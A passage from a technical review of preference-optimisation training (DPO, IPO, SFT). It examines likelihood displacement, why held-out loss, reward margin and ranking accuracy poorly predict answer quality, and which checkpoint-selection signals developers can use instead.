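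As the loss fell, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because none of the training data targeted helpfulness.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is the same problem as training it to prefer "No" to "Never", only with longer answers, and the probability that the refusals lost went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with no refusals.

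The remedy was to run DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the rates fell again. Discarding so much data is a drawback if good pairs are scarce, and here a developer could have removed most of the bad pairs by discarding those whose two answers had the same refusal label. CHES is more useful where no such label exists. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset, though the right cut-off probably varies between datasets.

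*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for direct alignment algorithms and cites the refusal experiment as its example.

### Why answers can improve while chosen answers fall

DPO often makes chat models better at following instructions. Razin and colleagues reasonably infer from this that displacement may often be benign in such models.

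Under the ideal policy that DPO aims for, some chosen answers lose probability. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds the normalising term β log Z(x), which is at least as large as the average reward of the reference model's answers. A chosen answer worse than that average should therefore become less likely. "Chosen" means only that the answer beat one rival, and if a weak model wrote both, the reference model's average answer may already be better than either.

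That defence works only if the probability goes to better answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the objective has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of good answers that are missing from the comparisons. They can become more likely only through what they share with the chosen answers.

Another reason is that an answer's loss of probability can be concentrated in one token. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, computed the log-ratio of each token separately after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Most tokens rose or fell by less than 2.5 nats, but the worst token in each answer had typically lost about 10 nats, which makes it some 22,000 times less likely. Suppose that 99 tokens of a 100-token answer gain 0.05 nats each and one loses 10. The answer loses about 5 nats overall and its logged reward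 is negative, even though only one token has become less likely. When the model writes its own answer, it will pick a different token there and may continue just as well.

Im and colleagues offer this as the reason DPO improves answers even though the chosen ones become less likely. The explanation fits their measurements, but the displacement isn't benign if the outlier is a word that changes the answer's meaning, such as the "not" in a refusal.

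### Likelihood and win probability in Cohere's models

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether making chosen answers more likely improves quality. They trained Cohere's 7B and 35B Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six values of each method's main setting and measuring the models repeatedly during a single epoch. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs. The other was a private collection of over 100,000 examples that included code, safety and tool use.

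Win probability first rose and then fell as the chosen answers became more likely, so the best checkpoints had middling likelihoods. A curve with one bend always fits at least as well as a straight line, but on the UltraFeedback results it reduced the error substantially, by 24% for the 7B models and 26% for the 35B models.

The gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected answers was no better at predicting win probability. The runs with the widest gaps didn't have the highest win probabilities, and under DPO and IPO their win probability fell after about 1,000 steps. The best checkpoints were also not always among those with the best available combination of high likelihood for chosen answers and low likelihood for rejected ones. Answer length doesn't explain this pattern, since its correlation with the likelihood of chosen answers was not statistically significant for either the 7B models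 (−0.11) or the 35B models (0.20).

Shi and colleagues attribute the results to diversity. A model that gives the chosen answers slightly less probability leaves more for other wordings, and such models did use a wider variety of phrases across their answers. They think this helps on unfamiliar prompts, up to a point. On factual questions, however, higher likelihoods went along with better scores on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, where recalling a name or a date depends on the exact words and variety doesn't help.

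The diversity explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Changing beta alters the likelihood, the gap, the diversity and the distance from the reference model together, so any of these could have caused the change in quality. The experiment also relied on a closed reward model alone to judge open-ended answers. It gives stronger support to the negative finding that neither a higher likelihood nor a wider gap reliably indicated better answers across three losses and two model sizes.

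### Two warning signs

If a small fall in likelihood can help and a large one hurts, developers need a way to tell when to stop. Shi and colleagues propose watching the ten most likely next tokens.

Under DPO and IPO, the entropy over those ten tokens rose early in training and later fell. For example, if the chosen answer's word has a probability of 0.6 at some position and two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.30 bits. If training changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, entropy rises to 1.52 bits. If it then changes them to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, entropy falls to 1.16 bits, with most of the probability now on a word that the chosen answer didn't contain. Entropy and win probability often changed direction at the same point in training.

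The hinge models did not show this warning sign, since their entropy kept rising, but the total probability of their top ten tokens fell. The models then produce unlikely tokens more often, which can make them switch languages in the middle of an answer.

Both signs take little compute and, unlike the margin, describe the model's whole next-token distribution. They have been tested less thoroughly than the paper's confident wording suggests. Shi and colleagues found them by comparing curves from their own runs, and a developer has to know which of the two to monitor for a given loss. There is also no universal threshold because, as Shi and colleagues point out, some prompts, such as a request for a random number, need a broad distribution.

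### Holding the chosen answers up

The common precaution is to add an SFT term on the chosen answers. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models trained this way, and say the term is meant to keep the desired formatting and stop chosen answers from losing probability.

In the gradient formula, the extra SFT term adds a multiple of ‖g_w‖² to the chosen answer's change. With the earlier numbers (4, 9 and an overlap of 5), the chosen answer becomes more likely if the SFT term's weight is more than a quarter of the DPO term's current weight. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks during training as the pair's margin grows, while the SFT term keeps its full weight, so late in a run the model may be mostly imitating the chosen answers again.

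The evidence for adding an SFT term is mixed. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. Shi and colleagues tested the term at four weights and three values of beta. It made little difference to performance when it barely changed the likelihoods, and when it changed them more, quality showed the same rise and fall. A developer who uses the term to control likelihood still has to find out which likelihood is best.

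Results from DPO-Shift support the same conclusion. The method multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f below 1, so training does less to lower the probability of whatever the two answers share. With f at 0.75, the chosen answer in the gradient example changes by 4 − 0.75 × 5 = +0.25 instead of −1, and the gap grows by 2 instead of 3. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback with sixteen settings of f, some fixed and some changing during training. Seven settings beat DPO on MT-bench for Llama, and three for Qwen.

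With DPO-Shift at a fixed f of 0.95, the chosen answers had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. The difference is 1.4 nats per token, or almost 300 nats over a 200-token answer. This large gain in likelihood did not improve the MT-bench score, which was 6.44 against DPO's 6.51 for Llama and identical to DPO's for Qwen. DPO-Shift did better in a separate win-rate test, but its judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to consider how close each response came to it, which favours a method that stays near the chosen text.

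Other recent fixes are more selective:

- Gate-DPO reduces the push on a rejected answer only when that answer is already unlikely. In its default form, an answer whose tokens have an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.10 gets half the usual weight, and one at 0.05 gets about 8%. Mouiche and Bahi report that judges favoured the gated models' answers.
- N-DPO, the method of Im and colleagues, penalises any change in the combined per-token probability of the two answers, so that what one loses the other should gain. They report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. N-DPO also normalises the DPO term by length, so the penalty may not deserve all the credit.
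- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and looks for versions under which training doesn't drive both answers towards zero.

The success of these methods suggests that harmful displacement is worth preventing. It doesn't show that making chosen answers more likely is good in itself, because each method also changes the likelihood of rejected and unrelated answers.

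An SFT term makes most sense when the chosen answer has nearly the only acceptable content or form, as with a factual question or a fixed output format. For open-ended chat, a modest drop in the probability of the chosen answers doesn't by itself justify adding the term.

### The sign of the chosen reward

TRL already logs `rewards/chosen`, which is negative when the policy gives the chosen answers less probability than the reference model does. Its sign, unlike the size of a margin, doesn't depend on beta. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) found this sign more useful than margin or accuracy for choosing a checkpoint.

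Tang worked with Qwen3.5-9B on tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 customer-service tasks in which the model has to call the right tools while talking to a simulated user. To build preference pairs, he looked for tasks that the model had sometimes completed and sometimes failed, and found the turn where the two attempts diverged. The action from the successful attempt became the chosen answer and the action from the failed one the rejected answer. This gave 161 pairs. He trained sixteen DPO configurations with different betas, learning rates and numbers of steps, ran them on the benchmark, and published figures for three:

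| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | improved in three of four domains |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | severe forgetting in airline and retail |

A developer who selected for the widest margin or the highest accuracy would have deployed the worst of the three. The mechanism makes sense for tool calls because they often have few equally good alternatives. For example, a customer-service agent should look up a reservation before cancelling it, so if training makes the chosen action less likely, the correct action usually becomes less likely too.

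Still, this is weak evidence for a general rule. The winning configuration's chosen reward was barely above zero, and the two failures also had more training steps, one of them with a higher learning rate. The sign of the chosen reward may have reflected how much each run had changed the model, in which case the number of steps would have been as good an indicator. The preference pairs and the evaluation came from the same tasks, and with one model and no error bars, even the benefit of the best checkpoint is uncertain. Compared with the same agent without DPO, the best checkpoint did better on 12 airline tasks and worse on 7, and better on 28 retail tasks and worse on 18. A sign test on those counts gives p-values of about 0.36 and 0.18.

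The rule also conflicts with the Cohere results. Those DPO and IPO models improved early in training while their chosen answers became less likely, so rejecting every checkpoint with a negative chosen reward would probably have discarded some of the best ones. For a chat model, a negative chosen reward is a reason to read a sample of its answers and see what has become more likely instead.

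## Whether held-out loss picks the best model within one method

Many of the problems so far come from comparing runs that differ in method, data or reference model. A developer who trains one model with DPO on one dataset avoids these problems, and computing the loss on held-out pairs prevents memorised labels from lowering it. The developer still has to choose a learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), a beta and when to stop training. Held-out loss should be able to guide these choices if it can guide any choice between models.

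### DPO at five model sizes

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* tests this idea on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with DPO for one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs. They tried 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and beta at each size, 70 in all. Nine of these were the same at every size: learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶, each with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. After each run, they computed the DPO loss on the same 1,300 held-out pairs.

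They then scored the models on eleven benchmarks. In the four chat benchmarks, a language model judges the answers. The other seven, which the paper calls static, have fixed answers or rules and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and the following of precise instructions. To combine benchmarks with different scales, the researchers subtracted each benchmark's average, divided by its standard deviation and took the mean of the results, Z. They measured how good a choice of settings was by its normalised regret:

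$$\text{Regret}=\frac{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{selected}}}{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{worst}}}$$

The best settings in the grid have a regret of 0 and the worst have a regret of 1. If the best Z is 1.0, the worst is −1.0 and the selected model's is −0.24, the regret is 0.62.

At 4 billion parameters, the models trained with the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins, so the best would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. The worst settings produced models rated below the model before DPO.

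Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss gave a mean regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. A random choice would have a mean regret of about 0.5 if the scores were spread evenly between best and worst, so choosing by loss was little or no better than chance. The lowest-loss run wasn't close to the best at any size.

Held-out loss was hardly better at ranking all the runs. Pooled across sizes, the rank correlation between lower loss and better scores was 0.10 for static benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 overall. With 70 independent runs, the standard error would be about 0.12, so these figures are compatible with no relationship or a modest one, but not with the strong one a developer would need to choose between two promising runs.

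At 0.6B, the smallest model size, the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat score. This result deserves less weight because a second judge ranked the 0.6B models in a rather different order. Excluding that size lowers the mean chat regret from 0.62 to about 0.53, which is still poor.

### The same comparison at a fixed beta

DPO loss depends on beta as well as on the model, so some of the mismatch could come from comparing runs with different betas. To check this, the researchers ranked the learning rates within each beta. They did the same with the reward accuracy that TRL logs during training, which doesn't change when beta rescales a given model's margins. In the table, a positive number means lower loss or higher accuracy went with better scores on the eleven benchmarks.

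| Model size | Loss, all settings | Loss, same beta | Reward accuracy, same beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Holding beta fixed helped at 8B and 14B, made almost no difference at 1.7B, and hurt at 0.6B and 4B. With only a few learning rates for each beta, the correlations can change a lot by chance. Even so, a developer training a new model couldn't know whether it would behave like the 14B model or the 0.6B one.

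At 0.6B, the runs with higher accuracy also had higher loss. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, because each run made a single pass over the data and TRL computes a pair's margin before the model learns from that pair. The more accurate runs may have given large negative margins to the pairs they ranked incorrectly. For example, a model with a margin of 1 on 60% of pairs and −1 on the rest has an average loss of 0.71. A model with a margin of 3 on 70% of pairs and −3 on the rest is more accurate, but its average loss is 0.95.

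These results cover only one model family, one preference dataset, and the standard DPO loss. The researchers ran each combination of settings once, so we don't know how much of the ranking would hold with a different random seed. They computed held-out loss only at the end of each run, so the results don't show whether it could identify when to stop training.

### When the search itself minimises the loss

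Held-out loss was a better guide to model quality in an earlier experiment in the same paper. An automatic search chose 20 combinations of settings at each model size to minimise held-out loss. The lowest-loss models had a mean regret of 0.16 on the static benchmarks and 0.39 on the chat benchmarks. At 4B, the lowest-loss model ranked first of 19 on the static benchmarks but sixteenth on chat. Averaged over the sizes, lower loss had a rank correlation of 0.67 with static scores but only 0.16 with chat scores.

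The wider range of settings probably helps explain the stronger static result. This search allowed betas up to 1, and its lowest-loss runs had learning rates of up to 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, almost six times the highest in the main grid. A wider search includes more settings that do obvious damage, and even a crude measure can separate those from the rest. The trials also started from SFT models trained on a different loss, which may also have contributed. A developer could reasonably use held-out loss to discard very bad runs early in a search, but would then need another measure to choose among the remaining runs.

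Benchmarking unfinished models worked better. After 600 of about 2,031 training steps, the ranking on all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the leader at step 600 also finished first. Evaluation took 29% of the GPU time that *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports, but stopping weak runs after 30% of training saves a lot of computation.

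Borrowing settings from someone else's run is a poor substitute for either. When the researchers repeated the nine shared combinations on UltraFeedback, the combination that had been best on the first dataset was the worst for both the 8B and 14B models.

### Stopping a run at its lowest loss

In ordinary machine learning, developers often stop training when held-out loss begins to rise, because the model has started to fit peculiarities of the training data.

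Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss gave a suboptimal model in the DPO runs by Barla and colleagues, where higher evaluation loss coincided with better win rates. The evidence is training curves from a few models, without repeated runs, so it shows that the rule can fail but gives little indication of how much worse its choices are on average.

A TRL add-on can monitor win rate during training, although Barla and colleagues describe this as impossible. But choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate tends to overestimate how good that checkpoint is. Suppose eight checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The highest measurement will, on average, be about 2 points above the true win rate. A developer who picks a checkpoint this way should measure it again on new prompts.

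Researchers have known about the decline in quality during DPO since at least 2024. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a hinge loss), with seven values of beta for each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

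For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, a pattern called over-optimisation. In the runs that restrained this movement least, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated passes can't have caused the decline. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. The smallest model declined almost immediately under every method.

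Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rate with a formula from earlier work on separate reward models. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b for constants, it is

$$W(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The slope is a − b log d − b, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, the peak comes at a d of about 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The developer has to measure win rates to find a and b, so the training log alone isn't enough to locate the peak.

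In the same experiment, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries. It disappeared among models of the same size. Results for the loss were similar. The loss's weak correlation with win rate is harder to interpret, because the seven betas put the losses on different scales, but a change of scale can't explain the weak correlation for reward accuracy.

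One number in the log does relate to distance. The reference model has usually trained on the chosen answers, so its own output resembles them, and the average log-ratio of the chosen answers is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx -D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

A negative chosen reward is therefore expected in any model that has moved from its starting point. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this quantity, they found the same rise and fall. This agrees with the results from Cohere's models, whose best checkpoints gave the chosen answers a moderate likelihood. Developers can use the chosen reward as an easily computed indicator of how far the model has moved, as long as they also generate answers to find out when it has moved too far.

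### Why held-out pairs can miss the decline

Held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same kinds of answers, so a policy can get worse on other kinds of answers without raising the held-out loss.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace this to the part of the loss that should restrain the policy. For a small margin m, the DPO loss is approximately

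$$\log(1+e^{-m})\approx 0.693-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

The term −m/2 falls as the margin m grows in favor of the chosen answer, while m²/8 penalizes large margins in either direction. If the answers come from the current policy, the gradient of m²/8 points in the same direction as that of a KL penalty. This no longer holds once the policy has moved away from the model that supplied the answers. The m²/8 term then constrains the policy only on the answers in the dataset, and part of its gradient lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected answers, which leaves more probability for answers that nobody has compared.

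Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers. The reference model gives them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. At a beta of 1, the ideal policy stays close to the reference model and writes the second answer 18% of the time. At a beta of 0.05, it writes that answer more than 99.9% of the time. The regularization on fixed data closely matched the KL penalty when beta was high, but the match worsened quickly as beta fell, and at very low values the two could point in opposite directions.

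Their remedy is to weight each pair by how much more or less likely the policy has become to write its two answers:

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

For a pair with log-ratios of −2 and −8, the weight is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. After a long run, many pairs may have almost no weight because the policy has become very unlikely to write either answer. Ordinary held-out loss still counts those pairs in full. Nguyen and colleagues limit extreme weights to keep training stable and report less over-optimisation, especially at low betas.

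The correction assumes that the reference model wrote the answers. In UltraFeedback, a mixture of other models wrote them, so the weights would correct for the wrong distribution. A weighted held-out loss might still be more informative than the usual one, but it would depend on a small number of heavily weighted pairs and could be very noisy.

### Supervised fine-tuning, where loss did rank quality

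Loss did much better in a study of SFT. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used datasets from four customers of their company, Baseten, which they call security, leasing, support and docs. Each customer helped build an automatic evaluation for its task, measuring, for example, the share of answers without a critical error.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for one pass over 5,000 examples from each dataset. In some runs they updated all the weights, and in others they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update). Each model then answered 200 test prompts, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers by the customer's criteria. After removing four runs whose models produced text that didn't end, they compared 220 pairs of loss and score.

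Within each combination of model and training method, lower loss went with higher scores. A rank correlation of −1 would mean perfect agreement here, since low loss is good:

- For Qwen3-8B with LoRA the correlation was −0.88, the strongest of the four groups.
- For Qwen3-8B with all weights trained it was −0.38, the weakest.

Fourteen of the sixteen smaller groups, one for each combination of model, method and dataset, showed the same pattern. The other two had correlations near zero, but each had only eight runs with very similar losses. Loss separates good runs from bad ones more easily than it separates two good runs. The LoRA grid covered a wide range of learning rates, some of them far from the best, so part of its high correlation may come from runs that would have scored badly on any measure.

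The dataset explained between 56% and 87% of the variation in final loss across the wider LoRA experiments, while learning rate and batch size each explained 7% or less. If a developer pooled the datasets, differences between customers would hide those between good and bad settings. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this by standardising losses and scores within each dataset and model before combining them.

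Loss can also misrank models from different families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but the judges gave Llama's answers lower scores. Different families split text into tokens differently, and a model can predict a reference answer well without doing the task well itself.

The training method is a third thing to hold fixed when comparing models by loss. Training all the weights gave a loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA did about as well or better on the judged tasks after the same number of passes through the data. A developer choosing by loss would therefore have picked full training, which is more expensive and did not produce better answers.

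### Why SFT may differ from DPO

The SFT loss has a simpler connection to the model's output than the DPO loss does. It falls when the example answers become more likely, so if those answers are good, the model has probably improved. The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answers become less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. The SFT loss also has no beta, so its scale stays the same when the learning rate changes.

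The way the customer datasets were built also favored loss as a predictor of quality. A model drafted each training answer, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised the draft until it passed. The customer's evaluation therefore shaped the training answers and was later used to grade the fine-tuned models, so O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not independent. Under those conditions, imitating the data closely is nearly the same as doing well on the test. The correlation between loss and quality could be much weaker with ordinary chat data, where the examples vary in quality and many answers would be acceptable.

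The SFT and DPO experiments also used different tasks, judges and ranges of settings, so they cannot show that the type of loss alone explains the difference. A cleaner test would be to train the same models with both methods on answers to the same prompts, then have one judge not involved in making the data grade all the results.

### When more passes raise the loss but not the error rate

Even for SFT, validation loss did not track the judged score when O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of passes over the data. With 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum by about the second pass and then rose until the eighth. On the harder tasks, it rose by 40% to 120%. The judged score held steady or improved over the same period.

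Overconfidence is a plausible explanation. Suppose a model gives the reference token a probability of 0.95 at 95% of positions and 0.10 at the rest, where it prefers another token. Its average loss is 0.16. After more training, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001, and the loss has more than doubled to 0.35. But if the model always writes its most likely token, its output may be exactly the same. The loss rises because the model has become more confident in the tokens it was already getting wrong, and a judge who reads only the answers can't see that change.

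Stopping at the lowest loss could still be sensible because it may protect skills that neither the loss nor the customer's judge measures. The researchers also ran IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. When they trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights on the support data, its IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. The judge didn't penalise this decline in general ability because the task didn't require it. The lowest-loss rule protected against the decline in these runs, but it might not elsewhere.

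That protection can be unreliable, as one pair of runs shows. Both made eight passes over the support data, one with a constant learning rate and one with a rate that declined towards the end. The constant-rate run looked slightly better on validation loss, at 0.13 against 0.14, but it scored 0.15 on IFEval, against 0.39 for the other run. This was a single comparison, but the gap is large enough that a developer who cared about general instructions would want to know about it before deploying the model.

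For the same total number of examples processed, training on 10,000 examples instead of repeatedly on 5,000 lowered the loss in all twelve comparisons, by 16% on average. The best stopping point stayed near two passes. The follow-up included judgments of only 50 answers per task, so it gives much weaker evidence about whether the extra data also improved the answers.

### Predicting the next stage of training

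Developers often use an SFT model as the starting point for reinforcement learning or DPO. The best model after one stage may be a poor starting point for the next, and a developer who keeps only that model can't find out whether another would have done better.

The SFT experiments give some evidence on whether a model's loss before fine-tuning predicts its loss afterward. Across models of the same family and all four datasets, the loss before fine-tuning explained only 1% of the variation in final loss for Qwen and 2% for Llama, while the amount of text in the dataset explained 58% and 61%. Much of this reflects how different the four tasks were. On any one dataset, larger models reliably reached lower losses, so the starting model does matter. A developer can learn something by comparing starting losses on one task within one family, but little by comparing them across tasks.

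*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* compared five SFT learning rates and found that their ranking changed with model size and type of benchmark. Only the highest rate was consistently poor. The study then used one SFT learning rate for all the main DPO runs, so its results don't show whether an SFT model with a lower loss, or a higher benchmark score, would have become a better DPO model.

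Reinforcement learning makes choosing a model harder, because it can only reinforce good answers that the model sometimes writes. An example with one-token answers shows how a benchmark score can mislead. Model A is nearly always right on 60% of the problems and nearly always wrong on the rest. Model B has a 40% chance of being right on every problem.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer, first 60% of problems | 0.99 | 0.40 |
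| Chance of a correct answer, other 40% | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Score with one attempt per problem | 59% | 40% |
| Held-out loss on the correct answers | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| Problems with a correct answer in 16 attempts | 61% | over 99.9% |

A developer who picked by score would choose A. Reinforcement learning would then have almost no successes to learn from on 40% of the problems, while B would produce at least one success on nearly every problem. Held-out loss favours B because it heavily penalises A for giving the correct answers almost no probability. In this case, loss is a better guide than score to what the model could learn.

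The advantage is less certain with real solutions to mathematics or programming problems, which can run to hundreds of tokens. A problem may have many correct solutions, and the loss on one reference solution also reflects its wording and layout. A model that solves problems in its own style could therefore have a high loss and still be an excellent starting point for reinforcement learning. Sampling many solutions to each problem avoids this difficulty because any correct solution counts. To find out which measure predicts best, researchers have to run the same reinforcement learning on several SFT models, including some that looked unpromising.

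## Whether scores on fixed pairs carry over to the model's own answers

Held-out loss, reward margin and ranking accuracy are all measured on existing answers, but users see answers that the model writes itself. Chen and colleagues checked whether preference training teaches models to rank given answers correctly, and whether models that rank better also write better answers.

### Rankings before and after preference training

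Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. They used up to 1,000 pairs from each dataset. They tested two model families, Zephyr and Tulu 2, both before and after DPO, so the results show what DPO added. The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher total log-probability.

| Dataset | Zephyr, before DPO | Zephyr, after | Tulu 2, before DPO | Tulu 2, after |
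|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, test set | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 23.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation set | 41.5% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 77.7% |

DPO changed none of these ranking accuracies by more than 0.7 points, while the choice of dataset changed them by more than 50 points. Models of very different ability also had similar ranking accuracy. On the HH test set, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, ranked 46.0% of pairs correctly, and Llama 2 7B Chat ranked 46.2% correctly.

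Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the HH data, using three random seeds for each, and recorded which of 1,000 training pairs changed rank during training. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss had fallen mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise.

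### The loss that a misranked pair needs

A short derivation explains why the loss can fall so far without correcting the rankings. Let c be the reference model's error on a pair, in nats:

$$c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

A positive c means that the reference model favours the rejected answer. The policy's own log-odds for the chosen answer are the log-ratio gap minus c, so the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the gap is at least c. Multiplying by beta turns this into a condition on the margin, and putting that margin into the DPO loss gives the threshold that Chen and colleagues prove:

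$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

If c is 10 and beta is 0.1, the loss on the pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313 before the ranking changes. Other values of c give very different thresholds at the same beta:

| Reference model's error c | Highest loss at which the policy ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| −10 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 |

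When c is 50, a loss of 0.05 looks almost perfect, but the gap is still about 20 nats too small for the policy to rank the pair correctly. When c is −10, the policy still ranks the pair correctly even if the loss nearly doubles from its starting value. The average loss over many pairs is therefore a poor indicator of how many the policy ranks correctly, unless we also know how c varies across the dataset. The threshold loss also depends on beta. When c is 10, the threshold is 0.644 at a beta of 0.01 and 0.0067 at a beta of 0.5, although the policy needs the same gap of 10 nats in both cases.

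Some real pairs have very large errors. In one HH example, a user thanks the assistant for advice on choosing a VPN service. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Pythia-2.8B had a c of 457.6 on this pair, so at a beta of 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰. After training, the loss was 3.05, far above its starting value, so the policy had moved towards the rejected answer.

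It's doubtful that a good model should rank this pair "correctly", because it would have to assign a higher probability to one particular paragraph of well over a hundred words than to a two-word reply. A model that gives useful long answers can word them in countless ways, so each exact wording is very improbable. A model can therefore rank such pairs poorly and still give excellent answers. Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones, which suggests that much of c reflects length.

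Even perfect training would leave some pairs misranked. When three in four raters agree, DPO's target gap at a beta of 0.1 is 11 nats, so a pair with a c of 20 stays wrong at the optimum. However, Chen and colleagues' median accuracies for perfect optimisation, 93% to 99%, look too high. Their calculation used betas of up to 10, and at 10 even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds between two answers. Yet for three of the four models, the lowest accuracy at any beta was about 90%, while the reference models start near 42%. To gain that much at a beta of 10, nearly half of all pairs would have to start out misranked by less than a factor of two, which is implausible for whole answers. The gap between ideal and actual accuracy may therefore be smaller than reported, but the measured accuracies are unaffected.

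### Distance from the reference model

Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with win rate during one epoch of DPO on Pythia-2.8B. They used GPT-4 to judge 500 of the model's answers to training prompts at a series of checkpoints. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in the run. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so the drop in win rate wasn't ordinary overfitting, and a developer watching only the test loss would have continued training.

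They also varied the reference model's influence directly, by multiplying its part of the DPO loss by a factor γ:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell+\gamma c)\big)$$

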